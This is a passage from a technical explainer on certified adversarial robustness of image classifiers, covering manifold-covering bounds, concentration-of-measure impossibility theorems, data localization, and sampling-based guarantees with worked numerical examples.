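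To bound their share of the tube of radius r, compare volumes. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V_d·r^d, where V_d = π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1). The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n. At each point of the flat, the tube contains a ball of radius r in the d − k directions at right angles to the flat. Its volume is therefore at least V_(d−k)·r^(d−k) for each unit of the flat's own k-dimensional volume. There is one grid point for each Δ^k of that volume. Even if we count overlaps as many times as they occur, the balls' share of the tube is at most

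V_d·r^d / (V_(d−k)·r^(d−k)·Δ^k) = π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1)/Γ(d/2 + 1) · (√k/2)^k.

The radius cancels. Putting in the numbers gives

π^10 · 5^10 / (1527 × 1528 × ... × 1536) ≈ 1.3 × 10^−20.

So every natural input is inside a ball, yet the balls fill only about one part in 10^20 of the tube of the same radius. The general theorem bounds the share for any n points on a manifold with k-dimensional volume vol(M):

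share ≤ n · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1)/Γ(d/2 + 1) · r^k/vol(M).

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the bound for curved manifolds too, as long as r is small enough that the tube doesn't intersect itself. For fixed n, k and r, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to (2π/(d − k))^(k/2) as the codimension d − k grows.

Rearranging the inequality shows that filling the tube takes at least 7.6 × 10^46 balls if each side of the flat has length 10r. The grid that covers the flat has about 10^27 points, and the smallest possible cover of the flat needs about 4 × 10^21 balls. The two counts for the flat depend only on k, while the count for the tube also grows with d.

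The bound understates how many training points on the flat are needed to cover the whole tube, because no finite number is enough when the balls have the tube's own radius, r. An input at distance r from the flat, directly above a point m, is more than r from every other point of the flat, so only a ball centred at m can contain it.

#### Why both results are true

The two results concern tubes of different radii. The grid was just fine enough for balls of radius r to cover the flat, so δ = r. The tube result then guarantees only a tube of radius r − δ = 0, and the version for flats, √(r² − δ²), also gives zero. The volume calculation concerns the tube of radius r, for which neither version gives a guarantee.

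Suppose instead that we want robustness to perturbations of up to r/2. On a flat, this requires δ = √(r² − r²/4), or about 0.87r, so the grid has to be slightly finer and the number of points rises by a factor of (4/3)^10, or about 18. The balls still fill at most about 2 × 10^−19 of the tube of radius r, but they now contain the whole tube of radius r/2, so an attacker who can move natural inputs by up to r/2 cannot move them outside the balls.

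This is possible because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer edge. The tube extends from the flat in 3,052 perpendicular dimensions, so multiplying its radius by a multiplies its volume by about a^3052. Even if the balls contained every point within 0.985r of the flat, those points would make up only about 10^−20 of the volume of the tube of radius r.

Volume is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve. The calculation does show a problem with training or certifying at exactly radius ε, because from a natural input between the training points, nearly every perturbation of length ε ends outside all the balls. Making the certificates somewhat wider than ε fixes this, regardless of the ambient dimension. But the balls must still cover the manifold, which in this example takes at least 10^21 training points, far more than any dataset contains.

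### What classifiers do outside the balls

These sample sizes are so large because the theorems assume nothing about the classifier beyond its certificates. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell warn that adversarial examples will remain if the method behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. Any further knowledge of the classifier can greatly reduce the number of certificates needed.

Suppose we know that the boundary between the two segments is a straight line. The inputs on one side of a line form a convex set, which contains the straight path between any two of its points. If this set contains a disc of radius 0.5 at each end of the lower segment, it also contains everything between those discs, which is the lower segment's whole tube. Two correct certificates per class are then enough, with no loss from δ. For a 20-dimensional flat shaped like a cube, it would be enough to certify the 2^20 (about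 a million) corners, regardless of how long the sides are.

Learning theory has a more general version of this point. The *VC dimension* of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear boundaries in 3,072 dimensions it is 3,073. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that if a family with VC dimension v contains a perfectly robust classifier, a sample of size proportional to

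(v + log(1/α)) / η

is enough to learn a classifier that is both correct and locally robust at a fresh draw with probability at least 1 − η. The learning procedure may fail with probability at most α. Up to a constant factor, ordinary learning without an attacker needs the same number of samples, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. The method draws random subsets of the training data, fits the most robust member of the family to each, and takes a majority vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reaches the same rate in v and η, and removes the ambient dimension from an earlier bound for a relaxed version of the problem.

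So the learner needs exponentially many samples because it is unconstrained outside its balls, and robustness itself does not require that many. But this guarantee is in sense 4, for fresh draws, whereas the tube result covers every point of the manifold. For large neural networks, the VC dimension can also far exceed the number of training images, which makes the bound vacuous. The method also assumes a procedure that finds the most robust network for a given sample, which adversarial training only approximates.

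A classifier can also be designed to ignore directions off the manifold. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project each input onto a flat subspace of lower dimension and then apply randomized smoothing there. The classifier ignores every direction that the projection removes, so its certified region in the original space is a cylinder, limited to radius R within the subspace and unlimited in the other directions. On CIFAR-10, these regions had volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier smoothing methods.

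Such a cylinder crosses the whole tube and avoids the problem of codimension, but only if the discarded directions don't distinguish the classes. For example, projecting the two segments onto the horizontal axis would place one exactly on top of the other. For two parallel 20-dimensional flats, the subspace has to keep a 21st direction, which separates the flats, and the classifier can still fail along that direction.

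Some learning rules extrapolate badly even under ideal conditions. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) considers inputs on a line, with one class spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other from 0.5 to 1. A histogram classifier divides the line into cells and takes a majority vote in each. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives a training point, so the classifier gives it a default label, in this case that of the upper class. Every input between 0.15 and 0.25 then has a wrongly classified point within 0.1. As the training set grows, accuracy on natural inputs approaches 100%, but a fifth of new inputs are still not robust at that radius.

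On the same data, nearest-neighbour classifiers become fully robust as the sample grows, and so do classifiers that weight training points by a rapidly decreasing function of distance. The tube result doesn't apply to the histogram because training points close to 0.25 have no certificate of useful radius. Dense, clean, well-separated data therefore don't guarantee robustness without the certificates, and whether the certificates exist depends on how the classifier labels points in the gap.

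Neural networks have no such simple rule, so how they behave between and beyond their training points is an empirical question. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own networks, trained on flats like those above, had adversarial examples inside the tube. For images, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* that adversarially trained networks became steadily less robust on CIFAR-10 as test images lay farther from the training data. When they slightly changed the contrast and background of MNIST digits, the networks still classified the digits correctly, but much smaller perturbations than before could fool them. Networks trained to have certificates at their training points showed very similar weaknesses.

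This would be expected if the training points are too sparse for their certificates to reach other natural inputs. However, Zhang and colleagues measured distances between the features a network computes, because distances between raw pixels worked poorly. Their measure is therefore not the δ of the theorems. The finding is also a correlation, and images far from the training data may be harder for other reasons.

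The classes of more recent networks still extend far beyond the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses two methods to estimate the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. More robust CIFAR-10 networks had lower-dimensional sets, but even for the most robust ones, one method gave about 150, compared with about 24 for natural images, and the other gave about 250, compared with about 10.

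## Which data distributions allow a robust classifier at all

The tube result requires training points that cover the manifold. A weaker kind of assumption concerns only how probability is spread over the input space. It can be enough to determine whether any classifier could be correct and locally robust at most natural inputs, but not which inputs are close to a certified point. If no classifier could be, no collection of certificates would establish robustness at a newly drawn input (sense 4).

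Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 seemed to show that no data distribution allows a robust classifier. They rely on *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions almost all probability lies close to any set that has substantial probability.

### An impossibility theorem on the sphere

Take the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, mark its northern half, and add every point within distance ε of that half, measured along the surface. In three dimensions, ε = 0.1 adds a narrow band, and the enlarged set covers about 55% of the sphere. In d dimensions it covers at least

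1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the points within ε of the northern half make up all but about one part in 7.4 million of the sphere. A random point's height above or below the equator is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.018, so nearly every southern point is within 0.1 of the northern half. An *isoperimetric inequality* extends this to other shapes by showing that, among all sets that cover at least half the sphere, a half-sphere covers the least once every point within ε is added.

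*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose the inputs of class c have a density on the sphere that is at most V times the uniform density everywhere, and the classifier assigns class c to at most half of the sphere. Let x be a random input from class c. The proof has four steps.

1. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes cover at least half the sphere.
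2. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a share s = √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere lies within ε of those points.
3. The input x is safe only if the classifier labels it c and gives no other label within distance ε, so every safe input lies in the remaining share s.
4. Class c has at most V times as much probability there as the uniform distribution, so x is safe with probability at most V·s.

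If class c is spread evenly over half the sphere, then V = 2. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, at most one input in 3.7 million is safe, whatever the classifier.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cube of images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Under the L2 norm, an input from class c is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

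where U is the highest value of the class's density. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U = 2, so at least 99.94% of its inputs are vulnerable at ε = 1. Two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart when d = 3,072. The result is weaker for the L-infinity norm. At a radius of 8/255 this formula gives no guarantee, although a tighter version does when there are many classes. If each of 1,000 classes fills a thousandth of the cube evenly, at least one class has 23% or more of its inputs vulnerable.

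The condition that the classifier assigns class c to at most half the space is mild, because with two or more classes at least one always meets it. The condition on the density is much more restrictive. A class spread evenly over a box that spans 99% of the range of every coordinate has U ≈ 2.6 × 10^13, which makes the bound at ε = 1 useless. The theorem therefore applies only to classes spread very evenly through the space, unlike classes of photographs.

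### Changed predictions and wrong predictions

Shafahi and colleagues count a point near an input as an adversarial example if the classifier's label for it differs from the input's true class, even if the point's own true class differs too. Suppose the true classes are the northern and southern halves of a high-dimensional sphere and the classifier is always right. Nearly every input is within 0.1 of the equator, so nearly every input counts as vulnerable under the theorem. The classes are too close together for any accurate classifier to keep the same output around most inputs.

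Other theorems count a nearby point only if it lies in the *error region*, where the classifier's output differs from the true class. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proved such a result for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) extended it to any distribution with concentration of measure. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates the general theorem. Let h(p, ε) be the smallest probability that a set of probability at least p can have once it is expanded to include every point within ε of it. If a classifier is wrong on a share p of inputs, then at least a share h(p, ε) of inputs lie within ε of an error.

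For a standard Gaussian distribution and the L2 norm, h(p, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε). If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, then at least 99% of inputs are within distance 4.65 of an error, wherever the errors are. In 3,072 dimensions a typical input has length 55, so this perturbation is about 8% as long as the input. But under this definition a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples, and this includes the perfect classifier on the two half-spheres. The two definitions agree when no perturbation of size ε can change the true class.

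Fawzi and colleagues (2018) also count changed predictions, but they assume instead that a smooth generator produces each image from a Gaussian random vector. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, then moving the vector by t moves the image by at most L·t, so concentration among the vectors carries over to the images. The images in this model can lie on a surface of far lower dimension than the input space. Low intrinsic dimension alone therefore does not protect a classifier, because one class can pass into another without a gap on a connected surface.

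The relevance of these theorems depends on how realistic their distributions are. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions, with assumptions that are unrealistic for real datasets.

### A robust classifier needs localized data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is *localized*, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a set of very small volume.

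The 2023 paper calls this property "concentration". Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, rename it "localization" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which describes how fast sets grow when one adds nearby points. Localization requires only one small set and no measure of distance. For example, in d = 3,072 dimensions, the uniform distribution on a cube with sides of length 1/2 is strongly localized within the unit cube, because the smaller cube has a volume of about 10^−925. Yet it has the same concentration of measure as the uniform distribution on the full cube when distance is the number of altered coordinates.

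In the 2023 proof, the data lie in a ball of radius 1, far enough from the edge that no perturbation of length ε leaves the ball. Suppose the classifier's *robust error*, the share of fresh draws with a misclassified point within distance ε, is at most η. The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class k has robust error at most η. Let A be the region the classifier labels k, and let the core of A be the points whose ball of radius ε lies inside A. The core contains at least 1 − η of class k's probability.

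The Brunn–Minkowski inequality then shows that the core is small. For two sets E and F, let E + F be the set of all sums of a point in E and a point in F. The inequality is

Vol(E + F)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/d) + Vol(F)^(1/d).

Take E to be the core and F to be a ball of radius ε. Their sum lies inside A. The region A is itself inside the unit ball, so F has volume at least ε^d · Vol(A). Therefore

Vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/d) + ε · Vol(A)^(1/d),

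which gives

Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · Vol(A) ≤ e^(−dε) · Vol(A).

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the core takes up less than 10^−140 of the region. Even for ε = 0.01, it takes up about 4 × 10^−14.

These numbers are less significant than they look, because shrinking any shape by 1% in 3,072 dimensions has the same effect. Localization is thus a weak requirement, and it can be weaker still when the classes are very unequal in size. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always outputs "dog" has a robust error of 5% at any radius, however widely the dog examples are spread. Here A is the whole ball, and the theorem shows only that the dog examples lie away from its edge, which the proof already assumes.

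If all K classes are equally common and the robust error is η, the theorem implies that each class has at least 1 − Kη of its probability in a small set. With ten classes and a robust error of 5%, that is at least half of each class. With 1,000 classes and a robust error of 1%, the theorem gives no information about most individual classes.

The 2024 paper covers attackers who may change a few coordinates by any amount. If a classifier is robust to changes in t coordinates, the theorem places a class in a set of volume at most C · exp(−t²/d), where C is at least 1 and depends on the classifier. Pal and colleagues note that people can recognise an ImageNet photograph after someone changes a few pixels, and infer that ImageNet is localized. But for an image with d = 150,528 values and t = 10, the exponential factor is 0.9993, so the theorem barely limits the volume. The factor falls to one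 in a million only when t is about 1,440. People may well tolerate changes to that many values, but the paper leaves the actual parameters for human vision unknown.

This inference also goes from robustness to the localization of photographs. Its premise is that people are robust classifiers, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists.

### Localized classes must also be separate

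Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k must place at least 1 − η of its probability in a set S_k, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. There is then a classifier with a robust error of at most η + γ.

The construction outputs k at every point within ε of S_k and farther than ε from all the other sets, and it may output anything elsewhere. If an input in S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, moving it by at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so it keeps the label k. The 2024 paper extends the argument to any measure of distance.

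This proof relies only on the separation between the sets, not on their volume. Separation plays much the same role here as the separation radius does in the tube result, except that a share η + γ of the inputs may now be exceptions. For photographs, Pal and colleagues argue that a small perturbation of a clear picture of a dog does not produce a picture of a cat. That is plausible, but it appeals to human perception, and they did not measure η or γ.

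#### How such data escape the impossibility theorems

Shafahi and colleagues' impossibility bound weakens as the maximum density of a class grows, and concentrating the class in a small region can make that density arbitrarily large. In an example that Pal and colleagues construct on the sphere, the distances of class 1 points from a pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is spread uniformly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is infinite at the pole, so the bound is vacuous. If the classifier puts its boundary where the two classes meet, a perturbation of 0.01 can change the output only for the tenth of class 1 nearest the boundary and, in high dimensions, for a negligible share of class 2. If the classes are equally common, the robust error is about 5%.

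The error-region theorems allow robust classifiers for a different reason, as the concentric spheres from the previous section show. The classifier whose boundary lies midway between the spheres makes no errors, but measure still concentrates on each sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere (radius 1), then 99% of that sphere lies within about 0.08 of an error. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but a learned classifier can come very close to its accuracy and still have almost no robustness. Pal and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a robust classifier exists, and they note that this is compatible with proofs that finding one can be computationally hard.

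#### How localization differs from a manifold

Any distribution on a smooth surface of lower dimension is localized, since the surface has zero volume. The converse is false, because the cube with sides of length 1/2 has full dimension and is still strongly localized.

Two classes can also be separated in terms of probability when their separation radius is zero. In another example by Pal and colleagues, each class fills a thin slab inside a box whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The first coordinate is close to zero in class 1, and the second is close to zero in class 2. The slabs cross, so the separation radius is zero and the tube result gives no guarantee. But few inputs are near the crossing, so for very thin slabs and ε = 0.01, a classifier exists with a robust error of about 2%.

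However, the weaker assumption gives little information about how many certificates one needs. Covering the cube of side 1/2 with L-infinity balls of radius 8/255 would still take more than 10^2769 balls.

### Measuring concentration in real images

Applying the general error-region theorem to photographs requires an estimate of h. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated it by searching for an error region that contains at least a given share of the images and grows as little as possible under perturbation. For the L-infinity norm, they grouped the most tightly clustered training images into boxes, used everything outside the boxes as the error region, and measured its growth on separate test images.

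On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.94% of test images grew to 18.13% when expanded by a radius of 8/255. An adversarially trained network from 2018 misclassified 12.70% of images normally and 52.96% under attack. A larger region, with 14.22% of the images, grew to only 29.21%, so concentration could not account for the network's vulnerability. The gap was small on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where the region grew to 8.28% and attacks fooled a comparable network on 10.70% of images.

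But the search was far from optimal. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which are regions consisting of everything on one side of a flat boundary. Adding all points within ε shifts the boundary, so it is easy to calculate how much the half-space grows. The method looks for a direction in which the images vary widely, so that few lie close to the boundary. For example, a half-space could contain all images above a certain average brightness. A perturbation of 8/255 changes the average brightness by at most 8 levels, so it can bring only images close to the cutoff into the region.

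Prescott and colleagues first tested the method on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, where the correct answer can be calculated. If a region contains half the data and ε is one standard deviation, expanding the region by ε must raise its probability to at least 84.13%. Their method found a region that grew to 84.18%, while every region found by the earlier method grew to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the half-spaces also grew much less than the boxes.

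| L-infinity radius | Box method (2019): test images in the region, before → after | Half-space method (2021): before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On MNIST, a half-space containing 1.25% of the images contained only 1.75% after being expanded by a radius of 0.3. The earlier suggestion that concentration explained most of the vulnerability on MNIST therefore no longer held.

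One slowly growing region is enough to show that concentration does not force a classifier with a 5% error rate to be vulnerable on most images. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets, and the figures support this conclusion. But the figures don't show that anyone can train a classifier with a robust error of 6.28%. That number comes from a classifier that is wrong inside the half-space and correct everywhere else, which Prescott and colleagues acknowledge may not be learnable. The error-region definition also does not account for how close the true classes are, so the measurements cannot confirm the separation that Pal and colleagues' theorem requires.

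### Certificates from an approximate Gaussian mixture

The localization theorems don't give a way to find the sets S_k for real images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes these sets computable by assuming a more specific structure, a *Gaussian mixture* with one component per class. Each class is then a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread, and S_k is an ellipsoid around the centre. The classifier scores each class by how far the input is from the centre relative to the spread, adjusted for the size of the cloud and how common the class is. This rule is called quadratic discriminant analysis.

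Each score is a quadratic function, which leads to a simple certificate. Let m be the lead of the top class over the next one. Moving the input by a distance t can reduce the lead by at most 2ct + bt², where c bounds the slope and b the downward curvature. Setting this equal to m and solving for t gives the certified radius

m / (c + √(c² + bm)).

Photographs don't form Gaussian clouds in pixel space, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues first pass them through an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features. They train additional layers to produce 128 features whose distribution within each class is close to Gaussian. If the encoder stretches distances near an image by at most a factor L, the certified radius for the image is the radius in feature space divided by L. (The formula in their theorem differs from the one in their proof, but this is what the argument supports.)

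The guarantee has also been proved for an inexact fit. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true feature distribution and the fitted mixture is at most κ, certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) lower under the true distribution than under the mixture. The drop is therefore at most ten percentage points when κ is 0.02, but the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing when κ is 2. The reported evidence of a good fit is that every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passes a statistical test of skewness and tail weight, but passing this test does not bound κ.

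However, the certificate at a particular image doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption, because the classifier is a fixed quadratic function of the features and the bound on its lead holds for any distribution. A poor fit would reduce the number of images that get both a correct label and a useful radius, and one can measure that number on test images.

The result depends on the assumed value of L, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate with CLEVER, a method that samples how steeply a network's output changes near an input and extrapolates to the steepest change. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large, and an adversarial example may lie inside the supposedly certified ball. The reported radii are therefore not strict certificates, unlike those from randomized smoothing, which hold with a stated probability.

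With that qualification, the reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 84.5% at an L2 radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. The best earlier methods in the paper's comparison reached 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%. On ImageNet, the classifier reaches 45.7% at a radius of 1 and 31.1% at a radius of 2. DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying, reaches 67.0% and 42.2%, but it takes 36 minutes per image, compared with about 2.7 for this classifier. If a proven bound on L replaced the estimate and left the radii about the same, the large improvement on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 would be strong evidence for using the structure of the data.

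## Guarantees for unseen inputs from random sampling

Random sampling gives a global guarantee without assuming a data manifold, localization or separation. An evaluator draws test inputs independently from the data distribution, runs a certifier on each and counts how many pass. The share that passes is probably close to the chance that a new input from the same distribution will pass.

### A bound on future draws

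Fix a classifier and a radius r, and draw n labelled test inputs. Let Z_i be 1 if the classifier gives input i its correct class and has a certificate of radius r there, and 0 otherwise. Let p̂ be the average of the Z_i, and let p be the probability that a fresh draw passes the same check. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, define certified accuracy as the average, while *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built for certification, defines it as the probability. Hoeffding's inequality connects the two. For independent values between 0 and 1 with mean p,

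P(p̂ ≥ p + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α, the chance of error we are willing to accept, and solving for t shows that with probability at least 1 − α,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

Suppose a classifier has 60% certified accuracy on 10,000 images. For α = 0.05 the margin is √(2.996/20,000) ≈ 0.012, so with 95% confidence at least 58.8% of future draws will be correctly classified and certified. This is robustness at a fresh draw (sense 4) with η = 0.412. The true η may be smaller, since a certifier with loose bounds fails to certify some robust inputs.

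Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs, which gives a weaker bound. If the 500 were a random sample, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Subtracting both from 49% gives a lower bound of 43.4%.

The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. A high input dimension can make certificates harder to obtain, which lowers p̂, but it doesn't widen the margin.

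This is consistent with the alteration argument, in which a classifier G keeps all the certificates of F and is wrong elsewhere, because building G requires knowing the certified points first. If G is fixed before the test points are drawn, most draws land where G is wrong, and p̂ is low. In the example of the two segments in the plane, suppose the classifier outputs B on the stretch of the lower segment from t = 1.4 to t = 1.6. None of the eight evenly spaced training points lies in this stretch. If inputs are spread evenly over both segments, about 1.1% of random draws fall in it, or about 110 in 10,000.

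If all 10,000 draws pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that η is below about 0.03%. Sampling could still miss a much smaller patch, since one with a millionth of the probability would usually receive no draws.

The order also matters when someone compares several classifiers on one test set and keeps the best. For m candidates, ln(m/α) replaces ln(1/α) in the bound. With 100 candidates and 10,000 images, the margin grows only from 1.2 to 1.9 points.

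A sampling guarantee for one trained network doesn't carry over to another network from the same training procedure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each. The networks had almost identical accuracy, but at an L-infinity radius of 0.007 the share of certified images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

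Le and Cao warn against picking the seed with the best result. The warning is sound for ten candidates and 100 images, where the margin of error is 16 points. They also doubt that more test data would help. Testing on 10,000 images would shrink the margin for the chosen network to 1.6 points, though results would still vary between seeds.

### Why training points do not serve

Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the sample. Training selects the classifier for its performance on the training points, so certificates can be far more common on those points than on newly drawn ones.

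Prach and Lampert construct an extreme case in which each input has d coordinates, and the first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary function φ of these coordinates determines the class. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign also gives the class. A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is always right on natural inputs, but a tiny perturbation can set that coordinate to zero. A classifier that rounds the first d − 1 coordinates back to ±1 and applies φ is robust, but learning φ requires seeing most of its values.

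When d = 23, the large coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations, and a training set of 50,000 points contains at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can average more than about 50.6% robust accuracy on new samples across all possible φ. But a classifier that memorises the training set can be correct and robust at every training point, at any L2 radius below 1. Its certified accuracy would be 100% on the training set and about 50% on new inputs.

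Restricting the family of classifiers can rule this out, as in Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem. But *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a proof that, without additional structural assumptions, bounds on robust generalization (how well robustness carries over from training to test data) must depend on the dimension. A held-out sample avoids the problem because the classifier isn't fitted to it.

### The gap between training and test robustness

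The gap can be large in real networks. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training set even under attack. Its accuracy under attack was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training set. Without an attack it classified about 87% of test images correctly, so most of the failure was specific to robustness. On MNIST the gap was small, with about 90% test accuracy under attack.

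They also prove that robustness can require more data in a simple setting where each class is a Gaussian cloud. With a suitable amount of noise, one training example is enough to classify 99% of new inputs correctly. For robustness at L-infinity radius ε, every learning method needs ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

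Training for longer can widen the gap. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network during adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% about halfway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its error on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, the error on attacked test images rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this *robust overfitting* and note that it cannot be detected from the training set. They recovered nearly all the lost robustness by holding out 1,000 images and stopping training when robustness on those images was highest.

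More recent methods have smaller gaps, but robust overfitting persists. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, compared eight methods under a ten-step attack. Accuracy was 2.9 to 10.4 points higher on training images than on test images for CIFAR-10, and 8.7 to 19.7 points higher for ImageNet.

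These smaller gaps partly reflect a poorer fit to the training set. Adding each CIFAR-10 gap to the corresponding test accuracy gives an accuracy of only 64% to 68% on attacked training images, whereas the 2018 network fitted nearly all of them. Some networks may fit their training data robustly without a large gap. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can do so, given a favourable balance between signal, noise and perturbation size.

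All these figures come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, but certified accuracy shows the same problem. *Lipschitz networks* limit how fast their scores can change, so the margin at an input directly gives a certified radius. Prach and Lampert found that such networks can fit the training data robustly but that their robustness generalises poorly, and that the amount of training data is the main factor. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) enlarged a Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 from 64 to 256 million parameters. Ordinary accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images from a generative model to the training set raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

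### A radius for each level of confidence

Certified accuracy summarizes all draws at one radius. A user might also want to know what radius to expect for a new input, given the classifier's confidence in its output. Exact verifiers can take this confidence into account, but Blohm and colleagues do so by sampling, in five steps.

1. Summarise every input by two numbers. One is the classifier's confidence in its output, and the other is the input's radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different output.
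2. Choose a confidence threshold c and a radius r. A counterexample is an input with confidence at least c and a radius below r. On a plot with confidence on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis, the counterexamples fill a region that extends down and to the right from the point (c, r).
3. Draw enough inputs that, with high probability, every such region containing at least a share β of the data distribution contains at least one draw. A sample with this property is called an *ε-net*. (The ε in the name is the probability β, not a radius.)
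4. Find a region with no draws in it. Its probability must be less than β.
5. Divide by the probability that an input has confidence at least c. The result bounds the share of confident inputs that are counterexamples.

The number of draws needed in step 3 depends on the VC dimension of the regions, which is 2. With three points, a region that contains both the one with the largest radius and the one with the lowest confidence must contain the third as well. Apart from a negligible term, a sample of size s is large enough if

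s ≥ (2/(β ln 2)) · (ln(2/α) + 2 ln(2s)),

where α is the total failure probability for the whole procedure. The input dimension does not appear, because the procedure reduces each input to two numbers however many pixels it has.

The resulting theorem holds for all radii and all sufficiently common confidence levels at once. Let p_min be a lower bound on the probability of confidence at least c, which the same sample supplies. With probability at least 1 − α, if no draw has confidence at least c and a radius below r, then

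P(radius < r | confidence ≥ c) < β/p_min.

In one setting, Blohm and colleagues use β = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and α = 0.01. The formula then requires 989,534 draws, and the theorem limits counterexamples to less than 1% of confident inputs. For a single pair of thresholds chosen in advance, about 53,000 draws would bound the probability in step 4 equally well. The additional draws let a user choose the thresholds after seeing the data.

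For each confidence level, the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence gives a lower bound to apply to new inputs. The bound concerns only stability, so a confident wrong answer can satisfy it.

#### What the experiments tested

Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 9.5 million parameters, and checked each result on 10,000 unseen test images. In 211 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level it covered. The other 19 runs failed this check, more than the roughly two expected with α = 0.01.

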